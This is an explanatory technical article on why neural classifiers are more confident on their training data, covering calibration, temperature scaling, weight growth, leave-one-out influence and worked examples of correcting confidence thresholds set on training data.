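# Why classifiers are more confident on their training data, and whether a correction factor can compensate

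## Confidence, calibration and thresholds in classifiers

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, to one of a fixed list of classes. Neural classifiers usually output a probability for every class, and the probability of the predicted class is called the confidence. Engineers set a confidence threshold to decide when to rely on a prediction. The system accepts predictions above the threshold and handles the rest differently, for example by sending them to a person for review.

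Choosing the threshold is fairly easy with labelled examples that were not used in training. Some engineers have none, because they trained the network on every labelled example they had. A network is usually more confident on its training examples than on new ones, so a threshold that looks right on the training data may perform quite differently in use. These engineers can find more labelled data, or choose a threshold on the training data and try to correct it.

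### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a neural classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes produces the logits 3, 1 and 0. Softmax takes their exponentials, 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their sum, 23.80, to give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The prediction is "cat" and the confidence is 0.844. Softmax guarantees that the probabilities are positive and sum to one, but not that 84% of predictions with this confidence are right, which has to be measured.

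The result of that measurement depends on which examples are used. Engineers fit the network's weights to the labelled examples in the training set. They keep a calibration set (which many papers call a validation set) out of training and use it to adjust confidences or choose thresholds. They use the test set only to measure the finished system.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. The forecaster put the chance of rain at 40 to 49% on 15 occasions, and it rained on 8 of them (53%), so those forecasts were a little low. Calibration can only be measured over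 many forecasts, not from a single one.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for a perfectly calibrated classifier as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. A stricter version asks that the probabilities of all the classes match their frequencies, but a threshold on confidence needs only this one.

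The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose 100 predictions are split into two groups. Sixty have a mean confidence of 0.95, and 51 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.85. The other forty have a mean confidence of 0.65, and 28 are right, an accuracy of 0.70. The absolute differences between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. Weighted by each group's share of the predictions, they give an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

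The absolute value in the formula hides the direction of the error. Here the first group is overconfident and the second underconfident, so the signed average is only +0.04. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical guide to adjusting the scores of a model called Laya, reports a real case of such cancelling. The overall gap of +0.027 looks negligible, although one category of items alone contributes +0.057. In one overconfident category, 240 of the 270 items had confidences above 0.8, which exceeded accuracy by 0.23 on average. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would not have avoided the problem.

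ECE has other weaknesses. It changes with how predictions are grouped, and a useless classifier can score well on it. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 calibration experiments, that replacing all of a classifier's outputs with the overall class frequencies calibrates it. Every input then gets the same confidence, so no threshold can separate good predictions from bad ones.

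The best-known correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the cat example's logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and its confidence falls from 0.844 to 0.629. With T = 0.5, it rises to 0.980. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class never changes. An overconfident network needs a temperature above one, and an underconfident network needs one below. Guo and colleagues fitted T on held-out examples by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a loss that penalises low probability on the true class. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It is probably still the most widely used method, although better ones exist. In the multiclass tests of Berta and colleagues, the best average result came from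 a method that fits a matrix of numbers, with penalties to keep it from overfitting.

With two classes, adjusting confidences is equivalent to moving the threshold. For example, dividing the logits by 2 (a temperature of 2) and accepting inputs with confidence above 0.9 accepts the same inputs as a threshold of 0.988 on the original confidences. With three or more classes, the equivalence is only approximate, because changing the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence.

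### What thresholds are for

The share of inputs whose predictions a system accepts is its coverage. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if confidence is at all informative, lowers the error among the accepted predictions too. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) credits Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener's work of 2010 with the founding account of this trade-off. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to trained networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability an error of 2% while accepting almost 60% of the test images. (An error here means that the right label was not among the network's five best guesses.)

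An engineer can choose a confidence threshold to maximise coverage, the share of inputs accepted, at a tolerable error rate, or can fix the coverage and accept the resulting error. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes the common procedure for fixing coverage. To accept 80% of inputs, the engineer computes confidences on a held-out calibration set and sets the threshold at their 20th percentile. This calculation doesn't use labels, so unlabelled new inputs would also work. Setting a threshold for a target error rate does require labels, to identify which accepted predictions were wrong.

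If the classifier is calibrated, an engineer can set the threshold using only the relative harm of false alarms and misses. In the two-class case described by Silva Filho and colleagues, if a false alarm is four times as harmful as a miss, the system should raise the alarm only above a probability of 4/(4+1) = 0.8. This rule fails if the classifier is poorly calibrated, and the engineer has to search for the threshold on data.

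When confidence falls below the threshold, the system may abstain, or it may pass the case to a person or to a larger and more expensive model. For example, a doctor may take over an uncertain diagnosis, or a banker may review a doubtful loan application.

Early-exit networks apply the last idea inside a single network. They have extra classifiers attached to intermediate layers, and computation stops at the first one whose confidence is high enough. This saves time and energy on easy inputs, while hard ones continue to the end. Sponner, Servadei and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Post-Training Augmentation for Adaptive Inference in Heterogeneous and Distributed IoT Environments*, build such networks for small connected devices. Each exit can have its own threshold and its own temperature. The experiments in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) fit one temperature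 per exit on held-out data.

In early-exit classifiers, the threshold is often chosen to keep average computation within a limit. *Theoretical Guarantees for One-Shot Magnitude Pruning and Compute-Adaptive Early Exit* (2026) gives a formula for the share of inputs that must exit early. If an early exit uses 40% of the computation of a full pass and the average may be at most 70%, the share is (1 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.4), or one half. The threshold is then the median confidence at that exit on a held-out set. If the median is instead taken from training examples and their confidences run high, the threshold will be too high and fewer than half of new inputs will exit early.

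### Two different comparisons

"Overconfident" can mean two things. A classifier may be more confident on training examples than on unseen examples from the same source, and the difference between the two mean confidences is the confidence gap. Or its confidence on unseen examples may exceed its accuracy on them, which is what calibration papers usually mean. The invented figures below show that a network can have the first problem with or without the second.

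| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence, training examples | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy, training examples | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Mean confidence, unseen examples | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy, unseen examples | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Confidence gap | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, unseen examples | +0.08 | −0.06 |

Both networks are more confident on their training data. On unseen data A is overconfident and B is underconfident.

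Privacy research depends on the confidence gap. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training set. Chen and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, argue that the various attacks all exploit excess confidence on training examples. The simplest of them, which *AdaMixup* (2025) also describes, guesses "member" whenever confidence exceeds a threshold. (It uses the probability of the correct class, which differs from confidence as defined here whenever the prediction is wrong.)

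The phrase "overestimation on training data" is therefore slightly misleading. It means that training confidences overstate accuracy on unseen data, not that they are wrong about the training examples. In network A, they are exactly right about those examples. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) found that this is normal. Across many designs, networks trained with the standard cross-entropy loss had an ECE near zero on their own training sets. Late in training, one of the paper's image classifiers had almost no training error and almost no training ECE, while its ECE on unseen images had climbed nearly to its error rate on them. This is expected when a network has confidence close to 1 on everything, since confidence minus accuracy is then roughly the error rate. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split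 for small networks trained with Muon, a recent optimisation method. An engineer who checks calibration on the training set may thus get a good result and learn little about how the network will do on new data.

Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on unseen data varies with the kind of model. Guo and colleagues found that the image networks of 2017 were overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the opposite in newer vision models on ImageNet. ConvNeXt tended to be underconfident, with 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094. Language models tend to be overconfident after instruction tuning and similar post-training. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, measured an ECE of 23 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 50 for the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, both on medical exam questions. None of these results measure the gap between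 a model's confidence on training data and on new data. An underconfident network can still have such a gap, and a threshold set for a given coverage on its training data would then accept fewer new inputs than planned.

### What a calibration set costs

The standard advice is to hold back some labelled data from training and fit the correction to that. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, explains that a correction fitted to training outputs pushes probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

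The calibration set needs labels, which can be expensive or impossible to get for specialised tasks, as Luo and colleagues note. It also has to be large enough to estimate the error precisely. Suppose the true error among accepted predictions is 5%. With 100 accepted calibration examples, the standard error of the estimate is about 2.2 percentage points, so a measured error of 3% or 7% could easily occur by chance. With 1,000 examples, the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

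The network cannot train on examples held out for calibration. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues trained on 45,000 images and held out 5,000, a tenth of what was available outside the test set. For a collection of car photographs, they had 8,041 images for training and 4,020 for validation, so they held out about a third. A team that already holds data back to tune its training settings loses less, since it can use the same examples for calibration. Cross-validation avoids the loss by training several models, each on part of the data, and scoring every example with a model that was not trained on it, but this requires being able to train the model again.

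A calibration set has to resemble the data the system will face. When Hekler and colleagues heavily corrupted their test images, temperature scaling fitted on clean images left EVA, one of the newer vision models, worse calibrated than no correction. At the highest level of corruption, it increased the ECE by 0.034.

The hardest case is a model that arrives already trained, with no labelled data except the examples it was trained on. The recipient cannot make those examples unseen again. Retraining the model with some of them left out may take too much computation, or the training recipe may be missing. Sponner and colleagues' software starts from a pretrained network, and when no unseen examples are available, it sets its thresholds on the training set and multiplies them by a correction factor.

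## Theory of why fitting raises confidence on the training examples

Whether a correction factor can work depends on how training affects confidence. The loss keeps falling as a network's logits grow, and larger logits usually mean higher confidence on all inputs, including new ones. Training also has an effect specific to the training examples. Each example's label helped set the weights, so the network gives that label more probability than it would have if trained without the example.

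### The cross-entropy gradient

Engineers train most classifiers by minimising cross-entropy, which is the negative log-likelihood under another name. For an example whose true class is *y*, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to *y*:

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

To see how the loss responds to a logit, differentiate both terms with respect to $z_k$. The first gives −1 if *k* is the true class and 0 otherwise. The second gives $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_k$. Together,

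$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y],$$

or the predicted probability minus the label.

For the cat photograph with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the gradient is −0.156 for "cat", 0.114 for "dog" and 0.042 for "fox". Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves against the gradient in small steps, so it raises the first logit and lowers the other two. If one step changed the logits by these amounts, they would become 3.156, 0.886 and −0.042, and the confidence would rise from 0.844 to 0.874. The network had already classified this photograph correctly, so the step would not improve its accuracy on it.

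The gradient would vanish only if $p_y$ were exactly 1, and softmax cannot produce a 1 from finite logits. The gradient from a correctly classified example therefore always acts to raise the confidence on that example, but it weakens as the confidence grows. With two classes, the probability of the true class and the loss depend only on the margin *m*, the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other. The probability is $1/(1+e^{-m})$ and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$.

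| Margin | Confidence | Loss | Gradient on the true class's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0181 | −0.0180 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.000335 | −0.000335 |

As the margin grows from 4 to 8, the loss falls by a factor of 54, but the confidence rises by less than 0.02. Softmax compresses large differences in margin into a narrow range of confidence just below 1, where many confidence thresholds also lie. With more than two classes, the predicted class has a margin over each of the others, and *No Free Efficiency* (2026) shows that confidence rises with each of these margins as long as the predicted class stays the same.

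This derivation is exact for any network, but it assumes that training can move the logits freely. All the examples share the same weights, so a step that improves the fit to one photograph may worsen the fit to another. How the confidences change therefore depends on whether some setting of the weights can fit all the examples at once.

### Weight growth on separable data

A linear classifier's logits are weighted sums of the input's features, so doubling all the weights doubles every margin. If the classifier labels every training example correctly, all the margins are positive, and doubling the weights lowers the loss on every example. Doubling them again lowers it further, so no finite set of weights minimises the loss. Data that a linear classifier can fit perfectly are called linearly separable. If the data are not separable, some example always has a negative margin, scaling up the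 weights increases the loss on that example, and the weights usually stop growing.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent really does follow this path. After *t* steps the weights are

$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}} \log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t),$$

where ŵ is a fixed vector that separates the classes with the widest possible margin, and the remainder ρ stays bounded for almost all data sets. The logarithm comes from the shrinking gradient. At a large margin the gradient is about $e^{-m}$, so the margin grows at a rate $dm/dt \approx e^{-m}$, and the solution of that equation is roughly $m = \log t$. Reaching a margin of 8 takes about 55 times as many steps as reaching 4. The same rate holds for cross-entropy with more than two classes.

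The larger weights also apply to unseen inputs, including those that the classifier gets wrong. If ŵ misclassifies even one example in a validation set, the validation loss must eventually rise at least as fast as log *t*, even while accuracy improves. Soudry and colleagues show the pattern in a convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs without regularization (an epoch is one pass through the training set):

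| | Epoch 50 | Epoch 400 | Epoch 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (norm) of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

Training for 8 times as long added 6.7 to the norm, and training for 10 times as long as that added another 7.2, so the growth is close to logarithmic.

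For deep networks, the proofs cover some cases but not ordinary training. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by *c* multiplies the output by $c^L$. Plain networks without bias terms have this property, with *L* the number of layers. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, the norm of the weights grows as $(\log t)^{1/L}$. The output scales with the *L*-th power of the norm, so the margins again grow like log *t*. For networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, the proof covers only infinitely small training steps. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to networks with residual connections, which add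 a layer's input to its output, but requires a training loss that is already very low.

These theorems describe the limit of very long training without weight decay. In practice, engineers stop after a finite number of passes, lower the learning rate along the way, and often use weight decay or adaptive optimisers. The theorems also don't apply if the network never classifies every training example correctly, which may happen when it sees each one only once or twice. The weights grow slowly partly because of the step size. When Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, a network trained on handwritten digits reached a training loss below $10^{-800}$. Weight growth is a good but only partly proven explanation of rising confidence in a typical deep network.

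If training and unseen examples had the same margins, larger weights would raise confidence equally on both, so weight growth alone does not create a confidence gap. If a typical training example instead has a margin of 2 and a typical unseen one a margin of 1, their confidences are 0.881 and 0.731, a gap of 0.150. When the weights of this linear classifier grow fourfold, the margins become 8 and 4 and the confidences 0.9997 and 0.982. The margin gap has grown from 1 to 4, but the confidence gap has shrunk to 0.018. Longer training can therefore narrow the confidence gap and still leave the classifier more overconfident on unseen data. Multiplying confidences by a factor is also quite a different correction from multiplying margins by one.

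Growing margins also explain why calibration looks good when measured on the training set. Morosini and colleagues prove that once the model classifies every training example correctly, the training ECE is at most $(K-1)e^{-\gamma}$, where *K* is the number of classes and γ is the smallest margin in the training set. With ten classes and a smallest margin of 8, the bound is 0.3%. Unseen examples have no such guarantee, because no term in the loss pushes their margins up.

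### Why a temperature fitted on training data fails

Dividing inflated logits by a temperature *T* might correct them, but *T* can't be usefully fitted on the training set if the classifier gets every training example right. For a two-class example with margin *m*, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m/T})$, which falls as *T* falls when *m* is positive. If every training example is classified correctly, the total loss therefore keeps falling as *T* approaches 0, and every confidence approaches 1, including the confidence of mistakes on new data. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves this for any number of classes. The proof uses only the logits and labels, so it holds for both deep networks and linear classifiers.

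A single misclassified example keeps the best temperature above zero, because lowering *T* increases the loss on that example, but it doesn't guarantee that this temperature is correct. Suppose 99 training examples have a margin of 4 and one has a margin of −2. The loss is lowest at a temperature of about 0.75, which raises the confidence on the 99 from 0.982 to 0.995.

Training has usually done this fitting already. Dividing the logits by *T* is the same as dividing the last layer's weights and biases by *T*, which gradient descent could already have done. If training has converged on plain cross-entropy, no rescaling can lower the training loss, so the best temperature on the training set is exactly 1. Weight decay keeps the weights smaller than they would be if training minimized the loss alone, and then the best temperature is less than 1. Either way, the training set gives no sign that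 confidence on new data is too high. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) makes a similar point against learning a temperature together with the weights. As training proceeds, the network comes to classify almost all the training examples correctly, so they provide little information about how confident it should be when it is wrong.

Other ways of fitting the temperature also fail on a perfectly fitted training set. One method chooses the temperature that makes mean confidence equal accuracy, but accuracy on such a set is 100%, so the temperature again goes to zero. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, as a safeguard for small calibration sets that happen to contain no errors. On the training set, this rule gives a temperature of 1, which leaves the confidences unchanged.

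John Platt, whose 1999 scaling method is an ancestor of temperature scaling, fit it on training data and softened the labels to compensate. With a target of 0.95 instead of 1, the gradient reaches zero at a probability of 0.95, so the confidence stops rising there. However, that ceiling depends on the chosen amount of softening, not on anything measured on new data. A successful correction needs information beyond the training scores, which can come from held-out examples, refitting the model, or experience with similar networks.

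### The influence of an example's own label

Imagine training a classifier twice, once on all the data and once with example *i* left out. The influence of the example on its own prediction is

$$\Delta_i = p_{\text{with } i}(y_i \mid x_i) - p_{\text{without } i}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

the extra probability that its label receives because the example was in the training set. The second term is called the leave-one-out prediction.

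If training finds the exact minimum of the total loss, this influence cannot be negative. Let model A minimise the loss on the other examples, and let model B minimise the loss on all of them, including *i*. A's loss on the other examples is no higher than B's. If A's loss on *i* were lower than B's, A's total loss would also be lower, which is impossible because B minimises the total. So B's loss on *i* is no higher than A's. The argument applies to any kind of model, but it requires exact minimisation, which training a deep network rarely achieves. Two runs of the same network also differ in their random starting weights and the order of the data. For deep networks, the influence should therefore be positive on average, but not necessarily in every case.

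An example left out of training is an unseen example for the resulting model. The average difference between confidence on an example with and without training on it is therefore the expected confidence gap between training and unseen examples, apart from the small effect of training on one example fewer. The larger weights that inflate the network's confidence in general also affect the size of this difference, because they magnify differences in margin. But the difference would not exist if training on an example had no effect on the model's confidence on that example.

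A training example's influence on its own label's probability doesn't always raise confidence, though. Suppose ten patients have identical records, seven of them are ill, and a simple model predicts illness with probability 7/10. Leaving out one ill patient lowers that probability to 6/9, or 0.667, so the patient's label had raised its own probability by 0.033. Leaving out a healthy patient lowers the probability of being healthy from 0.300 to 2/9, or 0.222, an influence of 0.078. Every label becomes more probable when it is in the training set. Yet the mean confidence is 0.70 whether or not each patient is included in training, because the healthy patients' labels lower the model's confidence in "ill", which offsets the increase from the ill patients' labels.

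This model has no confidence gap because it cannot tell the ten patients apart. A more flexible model with more detailed records could use details unique to each healthy patient to change its prediction to match the label. If a model classifies an example correctly whether or not it was trained on that example, its confidence is the probability it gives the label, and the example's influence can only raise that probability. The gap should therefore be largest in models that fit nearly all their training labels, as many neural networks do.

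### Efron's optimism

Statisticians have long studied what this influence does to error rates. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, compared the error on the data used for fitting with the error to expect on new labels drawn for the same inputs. The second minus the first is the optimism of the training error. For two classes labelled 0 and 1, and with cross-entropy as the measure of error, Efron's theorem gives

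$$\text{expected optimism} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{cov}(y_i, \hat{z}_i),$$

where $\hat{z}_i$ is the fitted log-odds of class 1, that is, its logit minus the logit of class 0. (Efron used the deviance, which is twice the cross-entropy, so the original formula has a factor of 2.)

Suppose we drew all the labels afresh many times and refitted the model each time. If the log-odds for example *i* tend to be higher when its label is 1 than when it is 0, the model is following that label, including its random part. The training loss is then lower than the loss on a new label would be. If the log-odds don't depend on the example's own label, the covariance between the two is zero and the example adds no optimism.

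The covariance also equals π(1 − π) times the average change in log-odds when the label switches from 0 to 1, where π is the true probability that the label is 1. If the switch raises the log-odds by 2, an example with π = 0.5 contributes 0.5 to the sum, while one with π = 0.99 contributes only about 0.02 because its label is almost always 1.

Efron illustrates the effect with a football player's field-goal attempts. A logistic regression with two parameters, predicting success from distance, misclassified 31 of the 100 kicks it was fitted to, and the estimated optimism was 1.2 percentage points. The same model, fitted to a random 20 of the kicks, misclassified 8 of them, and the estimated optimism was 6.6 points. Each kick had more influence on its own prediction in the smaller sample.

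For regression with squared error, the corresponding covariance defines a model's effective degrees of freedom, a measure of its flexibility. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) points out that counting the variables in the final model can be misleading. Searching for the best subset of variables is itself a form of fitting, and it generally gives a far more optimistic training error than the lasso, a method that shrinks coefficients, even when both keep the same number of variables on average. A neural network's number of weights is probably an even poorer guide to how optimistic its training error is.

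Leaving examples out is the more direct way to estimate error on new data, but the estimate can be very noisy. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) fits a curve with five coefficients to 20 simulated points. The training error is 1.99 and the true error is 2.40, but the leave-one-out estimate is 3.59. A single point accounts for 40% of that estimate.

Efron's theorem assumes new labels at the old inputs, but a classifier in use receives new inputs, and this difference matters for images and text. If every label were certain, π(1 − π) would be zero everywhere and the formula would give no optimism. A network could still be more confident on its training photographs because it has learned what they look like. Leave-one-out influence includes this effect, since it removes the input along with the label. The theorem also gives an amount to add to an average loss, but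 a factor for a threshold depends on how the influence is spread over the examples, particularly those with confidences near the threshold, which an average cannot show.

### What should widen or narrow the gap

The mechanism suggests how the confidence gap should change with training conditions. These predictions need to be tested for deep networks, even where theorems about simpler models support them.

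Label noise should widen the confidence gap between training and unseen examples once the network starts to fit the noisy labels. A fox wrongly labelled "cat" resembles the other foxes, so the network can learn the wrong label only from details specific to that photograph. If the photograph were left out of training, the network would predict "fox". Earlier in training, noise should mostly lower confidence on all inputs.

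Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove a related result for logistic regression with noisy labels and at least as many parameters as examples. If gradient descent runs to its limit, the predicted probabilities stay wrong by at least a fixed amount, however large the training set. If it stops at the right moment, they approach the true probabilities as the data grow. (The right moment depends on the true parameters, so the theorem doesn't tell an engineer when to stop.)

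Noise may also limit how well a single number can correct confidence. In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) study overlapping classes, where some inputs could belong to more than one class. For a general set of such problems, they prove that temperature scaling of a model that minimises its training loss gets worse as the overlap grows, and becomes no better than random when there are many classes. Correction factors may have the same limitation, since they also adjust every confidence with one number.

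Repeated passes over the training data should at first widen the gap in confidence between training examples and unseen ones. The gap should be close to zero during the first pass, because each example is unseen until its turn comes and afterwards has contributed to only one training step. Each further pass adds to the example's influence. In very long training the gap in confidence may narrow again, as in the example with margins of 8 and 4, while the difference in margins keeps growing.

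Larger models can fit individual examples more closely, so they should have larger confidence gaps. Guo and colleagues found that ECE on unseen images grew with the depth and width of a network trained on CIFAR-100. They suggest that extra capacity lets the larger networks lower the training loss by raising confidence, but they don't claim to have shown cause and effect, and they measured ECE rather than the confidence gap. The gap also may not grow steadily with model size. In the simplified models of *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022), the calibration error peaks around the size at which a model can only just fit all its training labels. Temperature scaling removes the peak. The prediction is therefore fairly firm for models too small to fit all their training labels and much weaker beyond that size.

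Data augmentation, such as random cropping and flipping, should narrow the gap. Each pass uses a slightly different version of each photograph, so the network has to fit a neighbourhood of images and can rely less on one exact picture. Morosini and colleagues found evidence that neighbourhoods matter by adding terms to the loss that keep margins large when an image changes slightly. For a small network trained with the Muon optimiser, this cut the test ECE from 0.065 to 0.019 without reducing accuracy. With another optimiser, the ECE was already low and fell only from 0.020 to 0.017.

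Mixup, a stronger kind of augmentation, blends two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. If a blend is labelled 70% cat and 30% dog, the gradient is zero when the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, so training no longer pushes confidence up without limit. Chidambaram and Ge prove that training on a modified form of mixup can give reasonably good calibration for the overlapping classes they study.

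Regularization should narrow the gap by limiting the weights. Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, often written $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2$, and the weights stop growing when the penalty's gradient balances the loss's gradient. With one example and one weight, where the margin equals the weight, λ = 0.01 stops the margin at about 3.4 and the confidence at 0.966, while λ = 0.001 stops them at about 5.2 and 0.995. Early stopping works similarly. For smooth convex losses such as that of logistic regression, Wu and colleagues prove that the weights at any stopping time are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as large as those from a matching strength of weight decay, and point within 45 degrees of them.

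Guo and colleagues found that calibration on unseen images kept improving as they increased weight decay well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Tuning weight decay for accuracy alone may therefore leave much of the excess confidence in place. However, the benefit is not reliable across methods and tasks. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, survey weight decay, early stopping, mixup and similar remedies, and find that they lack firm theoretical guarantees and that several studies report disappointing results.

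## A worked calculation of how training data misplace a threshold

An engineer who knows only that a network is more confident on its training examples can't tell whether to raise or lower a threshold. That also depends on what the threshold is for, as an invented example with round numbers shows.

Imagine a classifier whose confidence is always 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65. The engineer can set the threshold at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 or 0.6. The invented results below cover 1,000 training examples and 1,000 unseen examples from the same source.

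| Confidence | Training examples | Correct | Unseen examples | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 800 (100%) | 600 | 570 (95%) |
| 0.85 | 100 | 97 (97%) | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| 0.75 | 60 | 56 (93%) | 120 | 80 (67%) |
| 0.65 | 40 | 34 (85%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |

Mean confidence is 0.916 on the training examples and 0.882 on the unseen ones, a confidence gap of 0.034. Accuracy falls much further, from 98.7% to 85%. Fewer unseen examples reach the top group, and in every group a smaller share of the predictions is right. Adding up the groups above each threshold gives the engineer's options:

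| Threshold | Training examples accepted | Accuracy among them | Unseen examples accepted | Accuracy among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 100% | 60% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 99.7% | 80% | 91.3% |
| 0.7 | 96% | 99.3% | 92% | 88.0% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 85% |

### A threshold for accuracy

Suppose the engineer wants to accept as many predictions as possible while keeping at least 95% of the accepted ones right. Pugnana and colleagues call this the bounded-improvement problem. The obvious rule is to take the lowest threshold that meets the target. On the training data all four thresholds meet it, so the engineer picks 0.6 and the system accepts everything. On new data only 85% of its predictions are right, or 150 errors per 1,000 instead of the 50 allowed. The right threshold is 0.9, so the correction factor is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

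The same thing happened in a simulation in *Calibrating Black Box Classification Models through the Thresholding Method* (Srinivasan, 2017). The classifier treated each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points, a simpler model than a neural network. It had 60 training points in 15 dimensions, and the target was an error of at most 20%. Every threshold met the target on the training points, so the rule accepted everything, and the test error averaged 31.2% over 50 repetitions. When Srinivasan moved 15 of the 60 points to a held-out set and chose the threshold on those, the test error fell to 15.2%, but the system accepted only about 7% of cases. Fifteen points are very few for choosing a threshold, which may partly explain why it accepted so few cases.

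Such a rule can fail for reasons other than overfitting. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) used a logistic regression with at most nine inputs to predict whether a search system had found all the passages needed to answer a question. Bacellar fitted the model and chose the lowest threshold that met the error target on the same queries. Over repeated random splits of the data, the error on new queries exceeded the target 56 to 67% of the time. A model this small can hardly memorise several hundred queries, but a threshold that only just meets a target on one sample will miss it on the next about half the time, even if the first sample wasn't used to fit the model.

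The usual protection is a safety margin. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested one on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 independent calibration images and a target error of 5%. A threshold qualified only if a statistical upper bound on its error, not just the measured error, was below 5%. The score was the entropy of the softmax output, which is closely related to confidence. The system accepted 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. This error rate is so far below 5% that the margin probably reduced coverage, although the study covers only one training run of one network. *Learn then Test* (2021) applies a similar bound to ImageNet with 5,000 calibration images.

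In the invented example, a margin like this would rule out even the threshold of 0.9. At that threshold, 30 of the 600 accepted cases are errors, which is exactly 5%, and a true error rate of 6% could easily produce that many.

### A threshold for coverage

Now suppose the engineer wants to accept 80% of cases, perhaps because the staff have time to review only the other 20%. Pugnana and colleagues call this the bounded-abstention problem. A threshold of 0.9 accepts 80% of the training data but only 60% of new data, so the reviewers get 400 cases per 1,000 instead of 200. The threshold that accepts 80% of new data is 0.8, so the correction factor is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

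Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, report a real case. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and set thresholds for its softmax confidence on the training set. Every threshold accepted too few test images:

| Target coverage | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|
| 70% | 60.2% |
| 80% | 68.0% |
| 90% | 76.4% |
| 95% | 82.3% |

Over the six targets they tried, coverage fell short by 12 percentage points on average.

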